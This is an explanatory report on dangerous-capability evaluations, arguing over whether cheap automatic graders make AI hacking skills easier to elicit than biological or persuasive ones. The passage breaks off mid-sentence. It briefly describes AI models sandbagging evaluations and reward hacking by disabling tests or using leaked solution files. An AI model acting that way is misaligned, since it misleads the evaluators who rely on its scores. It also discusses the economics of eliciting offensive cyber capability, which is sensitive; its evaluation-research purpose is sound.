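# Why automatic grading makes cyber capabilities easier to elicit than biological or persuasive ones

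## How evaluators draw out a model's capabilities, and what a grader does

Companies and government institutes test new AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computer networks, help build a biological weapon or sway large numbers of people. In each test, evaluators need a way to decide whether the model succeeded. In cybersecurity this is often easy. A typical exercise hides a string of characters, called the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable computer system, and the model succeeds if it recovers the flag. A program can check this immediately by comparing the submitted string with the true one. In a biology test, the model may instead have to write a laboratory protocol, and no program can determine whether the protocol would work. An expert can judge it by reading it, or someone can carry it out in a laboratory.

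*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do on a task, by prompting, tools, sampling, scaffolds or training. A *grader* is whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded. Most elicitation needs a grader because it is trial and error. The evaluator tries many things and keeps what scored well.

The exercise with the hidden string is a *capture-the-flag task*, or CTF. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, write that a CTF usually consists of a task description, some starter files, and a flag for the model to submit. A *cyber range* is a more ambitious exercise in which the model must chain many steps in a simulated network. Both are *proxy tasks*, gradable tasks that stand in for a harmful activity nobody can test directly.

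### Why a low score is hard to read

A model that solves 20 tasks out of 100 may be weak, or it may have refused some of the tasks, misread a badly worded prompt or lacked a tool it needed. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, adds the possibility that the model underperforms on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. A failure therefore shows only that the model failed in that set-up, whereas a recovered flag shows that the model can recover that flag, provided the grader is sound.

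Evaluators of dangerous capabilities usually try to find the most a model can do, because somebody who wants to misuse it will not stop at its default settings. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen write in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that the same institute's evaluators would ideally elicit capabilities separately for each kind of user, with the tools that user would realistically have. In practice, they do it once, with as many promising techniques as they can, and treat the result as an estimate of what highly skilled actors could achieve.

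Scores can also be too high. As Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen point out, anyone can reach 100% by putting the answers in the prompt. A less obvious form of the same error is to tune prompts on the questions used for the final score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The network, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends as a starting point that evaluators tune on 70–80% of the items and report results on the 20–30% they have not looked at.

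*Elicitation depth* describes how far an evaluator went in drawing out a model's capabilities: which methods and how many graded attempts they used, and whether scores had stopped rising. Two models with equal scores at different depths have not shown equal ability. There is no agreed depth at which to stop. The Frontier Model Forum ties it to what relevant adversaries could realistically achieve with their resources. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a similar standard in the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers, which requires signatories to use methods that are at least state-of-the-art and that match the capabilities of potential misusers.

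It is easier for developers to list their elicitation methods than to show that those methods are enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates developers' published safety policies, gave one developer 50% on this criterion. Its policy listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use, but did not connect them to the efforts that threat actors would make.

### From prompting to training

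Elicitation methods vary widely in how many graded attempts they need. The order below is rough because a large sampling run can use more attempts than a small training run.

Prompting needs the fewest graded runs. An evaluator rewrites the instructions, asks the model to break the task into parts, and looks at the output. The International Network suggests as few as two to five test items for this first exploration. Adding tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access, needs more because the evaluator has to compare graded runs with and without the tool to know whether it helped. The *scaffold* is the program around the model that supplies tools, memory and a procedure to follow, and an agent is a model that works through a task step by step inside a scaffold.

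Repeated sampling means running the same task many times, which multiplies the grading by the number of runs. It also requires a *resettable environment*, a target that the evaluator can restore or copy so that every attempt starts from the same state. An evaluator can copy a file and start over, but can't do the same with a live system that locks an account after several failed logins. Wei and colleagues assume a single attempt in such cases.

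In *scaffold search*, a program proposes scaffolds or prompts, scores them and revises them. Wei and colleagues gave the model under test the earlier versions of its own workflow, with their scores, and had it write new ones. Each score is an average over a development set, which for one of their CTF benchmarks held 54 tasks, so scoring each candidate scaffold on that set takes at least 54 graded attempts.

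The remaining methods change the model itself. In supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts, the model tries many tasks, the grader discards the failures, and the evaluator trains the model further on the rest. *Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR) repeats a cycle of attempting, grading and training, often over thousands of steps. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero this way for 10,400 steps, with 512 outputs per step. That comes to about 5.3 million graded outputs.

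### pass@k and best-of-n

Evaluators who sample repeatedly need a way to report the result. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n attempts, where n is at least k, and counting the number c that succeed:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

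The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain only failures. Suppose a model makes 12 attempts at a CTF task and recovers the flag in 3. Then pass@1 is 0.25, and pass@5 is 1 − 126/792, or about 0.84. The evaluator averages each figure over all the tasks in the benchmark. Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@5 directly from the success rate, as 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁵ or about 0.76, is biased.

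Like pass@k, *best-of-n* draws several attempts, but the evaluator counts only the one that a grader scores highest. If the grader passes over a successful attempt, that success does not count. Pass@k only requires the grader to check afterwards, using the answer key, whether any attempt succeeded.

Without a perfect grader, the share of problems for which a model produces at least one correct attempt can be much higher than the share for which the chosen attempt is correct. OpenAI's early programming model Codex-S produced at least one correct program in 100 attempts for 77.5% of the problems that Chen and colleagues set, but choosing the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability solved only 44.5%. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found a similar gap for majority voting and for a *learned reward model*, a model that predicts the score a new attempt would get from past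 human judgements or outcomes. Neither method improved much beyond 100 samples. Automatic tests do not fully close the gap because some wrong answers pass them, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work in which such false positives limited what resampling could achieve.

How much risk a high pass@k implies depends on whether the user can tell which attempt succeeded. Someone with fifty candidate flags can submit them one by one and learn which is right, but someone with fifty candidate protocols, one of which works, still has to find out which one.

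### One step of RLVR

A *verifiable reward* is a training signal from a program that checks the outcome. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its method replaces the learned reward model used in standard training on human feedback with such a program. An answer gets a fixed positive reward if it is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise. A penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

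There are several ways to turn these rewards into an update. The one that Guo and colleagues used, group relative policy optimization, is easy to follow. The model makes a group of G attempts at one task (16 in their case). The grader gives each attempt a reward r, here 0 or 1. Each attempt then receives an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

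$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with a cap on how much any one step can change.

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is 3.87 and each failure's is −0.26. Training therefore reinforces a rare success much more strongly than a common one. It also uses the failures, which fine-tuning on successful attempts alone does not.

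If all 16 attempts fail, or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean and there is nothing to reinforce. (The standard deviation is then also zero, so *OR Else* (2026) gives a version of the formula that keeps the denominator slightly above zero.) RLVR can therefore use a task only if the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails. Larger groups of attempts also help. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers use far more samples per prompt with this method than with its predecessors because an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with other attempts at the same prompt.

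### Four kinds of grader

| Grader | Typical speed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Seconds for comparing strings, much longer for testing large pieces of software | Passes attempts that exploit a loophole or a gap in the tests |
| Language model with a rubric | Fast enough for hundreds of written answers | Departs from expert judgement on some answers |
| Human expert | Too slow to grade every answer in a large evaluation | Experts disagree with one another and have biases |
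| Measured real outcome | As long as the experiment or trial takes | Noise hides real effects, especially in small samples |

Programs are the most dependable of the four, but they can be wrong and are sometimes slow. The International Network warns of models that disable failing tests or find solution files left in the test environment. This is *reward hacking*, earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took too long.

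A language model can grade free text against a rubric, a set of written criteria for good and bad answers. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen use this method for answers of 100 to 400 words. For a markedly stronger or unfamiliar model, they typically have experts grade 50 of its answers per evaluation and compare the results with the automatic grades. They report values of 0.75 to 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is good enough for comparing average scores, but less reassuring when an evaluator picks the best of many answers, because the top-scoring answer may only be the one that best suits the grader's quirks. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen average the scores of their five answers per question, and they caution that best-of scores would need extra care for this reason.

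Training puts even more pressure on a grader of this kind. Guo and colleagues did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking with such models in large-scale training. They had no better option for general conversation, but they used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage.

Evaluators check language-model graders against human experts, whose own grades are uncertain. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen typically use people with doctorates in the relevant field. They suggest having several experts grade the same answers, because disagreement among them can reveal a poor grader or poor guidance.

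Measuring outcomes comes closest to measuring the capability itself. In biology, the main example is the human uplift study, in which one group of novices attempts laboratory tasks with a model's help and another group attempts them without it. The tasks are usually safe substitutes for the dangerous ones, so the evaluator is still measuring a proxy. The Frontier Model Forum calls these studies extremely resource-intensive and doubts that developers could run one for every model. It also advises caution about negative results, because a study with too few participants can miss a real effect.

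## The view that cheap graders make cyber the easiest domain to elicit

Most elicitation methods need many graded attempts, so evaluators and attackers should be able to elicit a model's capabilities most fully in a domain where grading costs almost nothing. On this view, that domain is cybersecurity.

Security researchers held part of this view before the term RLVR existed. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, proposed principles for testing whether language models can find flaws in software. One principle, "Perfect Verification", is that bug-finding tasks, unlike many reasoning tasks, can be set up so that a program confirms a solution "with absolute certainty". They also advised letting the model pursue different hypotheses in separate runs, because it handled several in one run badly, and this advice depends on having such a grader.

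### Why cyber tasks suit repeated trial

Wei and colleagues turned this into an argument about risk. They call cybersecurity "uniquely suited" to agents that improve by repeated trial, mainly because it has what they call a strong verifier. An attacker usually knows at once whether an attack has worked, because success means gaining access that should have been blocked or obtaining something that was hidden.

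In cyber, the grading signal comes from the target itself. An attacker can tell whether a break-in worked without the answer key needed to grade a mathematics problem, so the attacker has much the same grader as the evaluator. A high pass@100 is therefore more worrying for cyber than for laboratory protocols, because the attacker can also tell which of the 100 attempts succeeded.

Someone has to pay for all those attempts. Wei and colleagues point to ransomware, which they estimate brings attackers more than a billion dollars a year, and to the bounties companies pay for reported flaws. They infer that attackers might find even very large amounts of compute worth buying. This is the weakest part of the case. The budget in their own experiments was less than $36, which is too little to require such a large incentive. Money also doesn't set cyber apart, since advertisers and political campaigns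 pay well for persuasion. But the potential profits do give evaluators a reason not to stop at a small budget.

A good grader is of little use if the first failed attempt spoils the target. Wei and colleagues therefore distinguish stateful from non-stateful targets. A *stateful* target keeps the effects of earlier actions, and the attacker cannot reset it. One example is a network whose defences may adapt during an intrusion. A *non-stateful* target, such as a program file on the attacker's own machine, can be reset after each attempt.

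The methods available to an attacker depend on whether the target is stateful. On a non-stateful target, the attacker can sample repeatedly, or revise the prompt after each failure, until something works. A stateful target allows only one attempt, so the relevant score is pass@1, though the attacker can first train the model or improve its scaffold on other tasks. Wei and colleagues note that such preparation tends to be expensive. They conclude that at small budgets the main risk comes from methods that usually work only on non-stateful targets, and they want evaluators to assess the two situations separately.

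*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, an essay by a security researcher, makes a similar distinction. It calls a task industrialised once an organisation's capacity to do it is limited by the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) it can use, rather than the number of hackers it employs. This requires an agent that can search for solutions without human help and a fast, accurate verifier that also works without a human. Writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, fits well because the agent can do all its searching offline and the attacker uses only the finished product. Operating inside somebody else's network fits less well because one wrong move can get the intruder thrown out and end the search permanently.

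A live network is stateful for an intruder, but an evaluator can build a cyber range that imitates one and restore it after every run. Evaluators can therefore reset nearly every cyber test. This supports the claim that they can elicit cyber capabilities deeply, but it also makes their scores harder to translate into real attacks, because pass@10 counts a success in any of ten attempts and an intruder on a live network might get only one.

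Resetting is harder in biology and persuasion. Each repetition of a laboratory experiment uses up time and materials. In persuasion, hearing one argument changes a person's starting state, so each new attempt needs a new person.

### Judging an attack is easier than making one

The argument about training is similar. Breaking into a well-built program is hard, but checking a claimed exploit mostly means running it and seeing what happens. RLVR works best on tasks like this. It also requires many training tasks, which the huge amount of open-source software can supply. Developers have already built much of the necessary machinery, such as sandboxes and scaffolds for coding agents, to train models on ordinary programming.

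The general rule has a name, verifier's law, from an essay called *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. According to the law, the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train an AI to do the task. The essay lists five properties that make a task suitable:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- many checks can run at once
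- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution
- solutions can be ranked, and do not merely pass or fail

Recovering a flag has the first four properties but not the last, because a flag is either right or wrong. A laboratory protocol does much worse because no check on it is both quick and conclusive. The essay's example of slow verification is a diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether that is good for people in general would take years.

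The evidence for the law is weaker than the word "law" suggests. The essay points out that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But it also notes that hard-to-verify benchmarks tend not to become popular, so there are few of them to compare.

A similar selection effect occurs within cybersecurity. Agents in the *CyberGym* (2025) benchmark reproduce known flaws in real software, and one stated reason for choosing this task is that running the program reliably shows whether the agent succeeded. If evaluators favour the parts of hacking that a program can grade, hacking as a whole will look easier to grade than it is.

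Developers' practice is better evidence. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a training run that included cyber tasks like those in *CyberGym*. It calls them "well suited to RL at scale" because a public collection supplies tens of thousands of confirmed flaws. It also says the reward must be "accurate, deterministic, and cheap". Xiaomi's engineers ruled out language-model judges because they gave the same attempt different verdicts in different runs. They also rejected *CyberGym*'s own check, which could fail correct attempts, and wrote a simple rule that compares the crash an agent causes with the one in the original bug report.

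Where the engineers found reliable rewards hard to design, they instead trained teacher models on demonstrations and had the main model learn from the teachers. *MiMo-V2.6* lists scientific research among the domains where verification during training is difficult. This fits the view, with one exception. Aesthetic design made up 13% of the reinforcement learning tasks, against 4% for cybersecurity, even though no program can settle whether a web page looks good. The engineers graded open-ended designs with rubrics and side-by-side comparisons.

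### What a grade costs

Grading with a program can cost far less than grading with experts. Suppose an evaluator trains a model on 64 tasks, with 16 attempts at each task per update, for 200 updates. The evaluator then has 64 × 16 × 200 = 204,800 attempts to grade. A program that costs a tenth of a cent per grade would grade them all for about $205. Experts who charge $100 an hour and spend 15 minutes on each attempt would cost $25 per grade, or about $5.1 million for 51,200 hours of work.

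The hypothetical run is not especially large. Each update in *MiMo-V2.6* used 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts each, or about 25,000 attempts. If 4% of those were cyber attempts, each update included about 1,000 of them, close to the 1,024 assumed here. At the expert's rate, grading the 5.3 million outputs from the run that produced DeepSeek's R1-Zero would have cost about $133 million.

Hiring more experts does not remove the delay. In the simplest setup, each update has to wait for the current batch's grades, which take 256 hours of expert time. A team of 32 experts could complete one update per eight-hour day, so the run would take 200 working days. If the grader were a laboratory test that took a week, the run would last nearly four years, even if the laboratory could test all 1,024 attempts at once.

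Grading is only part of the cost, however. For a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain drew on interviews with 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build training environments. Most of the prices they heard were between $200 and $2,000 per task, and they cite an estimate of about $2,400 per task for computing during training. For 64 tasks, the total would be $166,000 to $282,000. Grading by the program, at $205, costs about a thousandth of that, while grading by the expert, at $5.1 million, costs 18 to 31 times as much.

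A reliable automatic grader also takes work to build. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations". But the evaluator does most of this work once per task, whereas an expert grader charges for every attempt.

### What a wrong grade costs

A language model could also grade a laboratory protocol cheaply. At one cent each, the grades for the whole imaginary run would cost about $2,000. So the view also depends on the claim that cheap graders outside cybersecurity make too many mistakes.

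Consider a model that succeeds in 1% of its attempts. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and a perfect grader will find the success if there is one. Now suppose that the grader passes every success but also passes 5% of the failures. On average, it accepts one success and about five failures out of every 100 attempts. The share of accepted attempts that are correct is

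$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.17$$

Drawing more attempts does not help, because the share that are correct stays at about 17% whether there are a thousand attempts or a million.

These numbers are also illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how rare success is. The table gives the share of accepted attempts that are correct, for a grader that never rejects a success:

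| Model's success rate | Grader passes 5% of failures | Grader passes 1% of failures | Grader passes 0.1% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

Evaluators looking for the first signs of a dangerous capability often face the conditions near the bottom of this table, where even a grader that wrongly passes one failure in a hundred is unreliable.

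In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same problem in programming. They used a benchmark's ordinary tests as the grader, then checked the accepted programs against a much larger set of tests. Weaker models were more likely to produce wrong programs that passed the ordinary tests. Some did this so often that even with unlimited attempts they could not match a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o. When accepting a wrong program carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

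Stroebl is also joint first author of the paper by Wei and colleagues, which treats cyber as an exception to this limit. They write that cybersecurity tasks "inherently have perfect verifiers", and that the gain from repeated sampling therefore depends mainly on how varied the attempts are. This is a strong claim, because Stroebl and colleagues list 20 earlier papers that used some form of verification, and only eight had a grader that never accepts a wrong answer. All eight used proof checkers in mathematics.

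An imperfect grader still helps. In the example, one attempt in a hundred is correct, but among the attempts the grader accepts, the share is about one in six. An evaluator who properly tested six accepted attempts would have roughly a two-in-three chance of finding a correct one. But that testing is the slow, expensive grading the evaluator was trying to avoid.

Training tolerates random errors better than selection does. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model the group-based training method that DeepSeek used as a competition between good and bad solutions. Let s be the share of attempts that are correct. Let J be the rate at which the grader passes correct attempts minus the rate at which it passes incorrect ones. In the simplest version of the model, s changes over time according to

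$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma} \, s^2 (1-s)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is above zero, s rises towards 1, and noise affects only how long that takes. If J is below zero, training makes the model worse. Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to the grades of a small model that was learning to write Python, and its performance changed direction at J = 0, as they had predicted.

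The grader in the example has a J of 0.95, so by this account it would still train the model well, but more slowly. The equation implies that learning starts about 2.5 times more slowly than with a perfect grader when the success rate is 1%, and about seven times more slowly when it is 0.1%. This counts against the view, because if a language model's mistakes about biology were random, they would slow training without preventing it.

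Defenders of the view can reply that the mistakes are not random. Rad and colleagues warn that supervision by AI can introduce systematic biases. If a judge reliably favours a certain kind of wrong answer, such as a confident and detailed protocol that would fail in the laboratory, training will make such answers more common. The judge's error rate then rises during the run, and J falls. Grader error is therefore a stronger argument about training if the errors are systematic, whereas random errors are enough to limit selection.

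Even a perfect grader cannot help train a model on a cyber task that the model never solves. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that the model already solved at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model therefore needs some cyber skill before training with a cheap grader can improve it, and today's models may owe much of that initial skill to their training in ordinary programming.

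### What the view predicts

A version of this view also appears in policy writing. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives two reasons why cyber threats are arriving faster than others: the whole operation takes place online, and AI development rewards skills that are easy to validate. It says that a biological attacker, by contrast, still needs materials and experiments, and that propaganda needs an audience.

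These contrasts confuse the difficulty of doing harm with the difficulty of grading. A shortage of materials can stop somebody from using a good protocol without stopping an evaluator from recognising that it is good. The view about elicitation concerns only whether evaluators can recognise good work and how often they have the resources to do so.

If the view is right, cyber scores should keep rising as evaluators use more compute for search and training. Wei and colleagues write that a strong verifier often allows log-linear improvement, meaning each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to the score. They ask evaluators to increase the number and length of attempts until scores plateau, and to show that the scores have plateaued. Gains should be smaller on stateful targets, where only preparation helps.

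On this view, scores on biology and persuasion tasks such as writing a protocol that works or changing people's minds should stay near the level that prompting and expert effort can reach, because beyond that point evaluators cannot tell, at scale, which attempts to keep. But a program can grade a multiple-choice virology question against an answer key as easily as it can check a flag, so scores on questions like that should rise with the budget, as they do in cybersecurity.

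## The views that general ability is the limit, and that other domains can be given rewards

Two views oppose the claim that automatic grading makes cyber capabilities easier to elicit than biological or persuasive ones. On the *general-ability view*, a model's hacking skill depends mostly on how well it can program and work through long tasks, and a grader adds little. On the *substitute view*, evaluators can build a usable reward in any domain, so cybersecurity has no advantage.

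### When every attempt fails

The view that general ability is the limit starts from a weakness in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the RLVR method DeepSeek used. If all 16 attempts at a task fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task, however accurate the grader is.

If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶.

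| Success rate | Groups with at least one success | Average attempts needed to get one such group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | about 1,010 |
| 1% | 15% | about 108 |
| 10% | 81% | about 20 |

The evaluator pays for about fifty times as many attempts at the lowest rate as at the highest. A free grader would not change this, because the model still has to make the attempts.

Real training sets tend to do worse than these figures suggest, because some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose a model solves half its tasks 20% of the time and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 10%, but only 49% of its groups contain a success, compared with 81% if it solved every task 10% of the time. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, prove that uneven difficulty always has this kind of effect. In a training run on school mathematics with groups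 of four, they found that 69% of groups were either all right or all wrong, which gave the model nothing to learn from.

*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the tasks a model almost never solves the "dead zone". On its set of hard problems, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that checkpoints with a larger share of all-failure problems performed worse, with a correlation of −0.86. But a weak model will fail more problems and score lower anyway, so the correlation is weak evidence of how much harm the missing signal does.

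Part of the problem is specific to GRPO. Nie and colleagues replaced the comparison with a fixed rule, A = 2r − 1, which gives every success an advantage of 1 and every failure −1. With groups of four, this raised accuracy on a test of school mathematics from 28.4% to 73.8%. A group of failures now produces a signal, but the signal is not very informative, because it pushes the model away from what it tried without showing what would have worked, and there are far more ways to get an exploit wrong than right.

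Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested several remedies on a graph search puzzle, including rewards for partial progress, incentives to vary the attempts, and better ways of working out which steps deserved credit. None worked if the model never produced a correct answer to begin with. Adding easier puzzles to the training set, with no change to the training algorithm, eventually enabled the model to solve the hard ones.

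This barrier supports the general-ability view less than it might seem to, because an evaluator with enough easier tasks may be able to get past it, and security exercises range from beginner to professional level. Another way past it, used in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, is to start the model partway through a known solution and adjust how much is revealed until the model succeeds at a chosen rate. However, an evaluator will not have a known solution for a flaw nobody has exploited. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists many other fixes, such as resampling uninformative groups, but says that providing a good signal for such groups without extra outside computation is still an open challenge.

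So some skill has to come first, but the grader can still add a lot afterwards. Raising a success rate from 1% to 50% is a large gain, especially against a live network that allows an intruder only one attempt.

The general-ability view supports the stronger conclusion only if it is also true that training mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) offers some support for this, citing studies in which plain reinforcement learning often failed to extend the range of problems a model could solve. If that holds for hacking, an evaluator who drew enough samples would find the same abilities without any training, and training would raise pass@1 a lot but pass@100 much less.

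### Where Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusually strong hacking skills, and initially gave it only to selected partners and open-source developers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether models could turn known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

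Outside evidence confirms that the jump was real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks and puts the model around seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. The model clearly improved at writing exploits, but it is unclear whether it improved at finding flaws, because spending on the search rose sharply at the same time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also describes a step up in a field where scores were already rising fast.

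Anthropic's own account favours general ability as the cause. Carlini and colleagues write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," and attribute them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

Some outside commentators, who openly speculate without inside information, suspect instead that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyber tasks with automatic rewards. They argue mainly from the uneven gains, which were huge in cybersecurity, substantial in software engineering and smaller in most other areas. In their view, a larger model trained on more data usually improves modestly at everything, whereas a sharp gain in one skill usually comes from training aimed at that skill. They accept that a model needs some successes before it can learn from a grader, but they think ordinary coding skill supplied those successes and targeted training produced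 the rest of the improvement.

Both accounts could be partly right, depending on what Anthropic meant by "explicitly". A developer's standard training may already include tasks that resemble hacking. If Anthropic scaled up that training without adding more such tasks than usual, its statement would be true and automatic cyber rewards could still have contributed. The newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic "didn't train" the model on security-related tasks, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic made. Some of the training may also have been accidental, if the model earned rewards by getting around restrictions in its training environments.

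Anthropic's later models provide better evidence. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) states that Anthropic intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, as it had with the preceding model, Opus 4.8. The results below come mostly from the Opus 5 *System Card* (2026), which also gives scores for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

| Evaluation | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
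| OSS-Fuzz: targets with at least a crash | 38.5% or 61.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: attempts with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage operations completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

(Opus 4.8 has two figures in the first row because Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 gives 61.5% where the later card gives 38.5%. They add up to exactly 100, so one of them may be the share of targets on which the model failed.)

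The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is the best public evidence for the general-ability view. Anthropic says it avoided cyber training for both, yet the rate of full Firefox exploits rose sixfold. On the table's four measures other than crashes, Opus 5 closed between about a third and three quarters of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. General improvement can evidently add a lot of cyber capability, even if targeted training accounts for all of the remaining gap.

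But the remaining gap is hard to explain on this view. Opus 5 matches or beats Mythos 5 on many evaluations of general ability and is nearly as good at finding flaws, yet it is much worse at exploiting them. If exploit skill followed from coding skill, the two models should be closer. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the difference partly to Anthropic avoiding cyber training for Opus 5. That is plausible, but the models may also differ in size and in other parts of their training, and the introduction to the cyber chapter in the Mythos 5 card does not say whether that model trained on cyber tasks. The gap also does not appear in every test. The UK AI Security Institute found the two models similarly capable on its cyber ranges, where an early version of Opus 5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in eight of ten attempts.

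Anthropic has also treated hacking skill as something it can adjust separately. When it released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it disclosed that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. There would be little point in trying this if those capabilities were just general programming ability.

The public evidence therefore shows that the jump was large and that a model can gain much of this skill without deliberate cyber training, but it doesn't show what training went into Mythos Preview. To settle that, Anthropic would have to publish the mix of training tasks or, better, train two copies of one model, with and without the cyber tasks, and compare them.

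Automatic grading could still play an indirect role under Anthropic's account. Developers train models to program partly by running the models' code against automatic tests. If programming skill carries over to hacking, then automatic grading produces some of what proponents of the general-ability view call general ability.

### Building a reward where none exists

The substitute view accepts that graders matter but denies that biology and persuasion lack them. Evaluators have at least three ways to make one.

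Developers can write proxy tasks with answer keys for biology. For example, a model can predict how changes to a protein affect its function, and a program can compare the predictions with measurements that a laboratory has already made. The slow experiment happens only once, and after that grading is as quick as checking a flag in a hacking challenge. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scored 7.7 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8 on protein tasks of this sort.

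Where a task has no answer key, experts can write a rubric for a language model to apply, or evaluators can measure how people respond to a sample of attempts and train a reward model on the responses, as researchers have done for political persuasion. Developers already use training to elicit capabilities outside cybersecurity. OpenAI, for example, fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss on biology as well as cyber tasks.

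Some rewards need neither experts nor measured outcomes. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) lists several, including majority voting, which rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. Majority voting works only if the most common answer tends to be right, and it is hard to apply to a laboratory protocol, since two protocols can differ in wording and both be correct. The paper also lists random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are correct. If a random reward improves a model's scores, it must be bringing out something the model could already do, which would support the general-ability view more than the substitute view.

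The best argument for substitutes is that cybersecurity relies on them too. Capturing a flag in a deliberately vulnerable system stands in for a real attack, just as answering a question about a protocol stands in for real laboratory work. On this argument, the domains differ in degree, according to how closely each substitute tracks the real task.

Substitutes also don't have to be perfect, because according to Rad and colleagues, random grading errors only slow training down. Most of the cost comes at the start. In the earlier hypothetical training run, with 204,800 attempts to grade, evaluators could measure 5,000 real outcomes at $25 each, for $125,000, and train a reward model on them. Grading every attempt with that model, at one cent each, would add about $2,000. The total would be about a fortieth of the cost of having experts grade every attempt.

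The main cost of a substitute appears when an evaluator optimises against it, because the score can then rise without the capability. A simple model shows how. Suppose that true quality and the substitute's score both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the correlation between them is ρ. If an evaluator draws n attempts and keeps the one with the highest score, its expected true quality is

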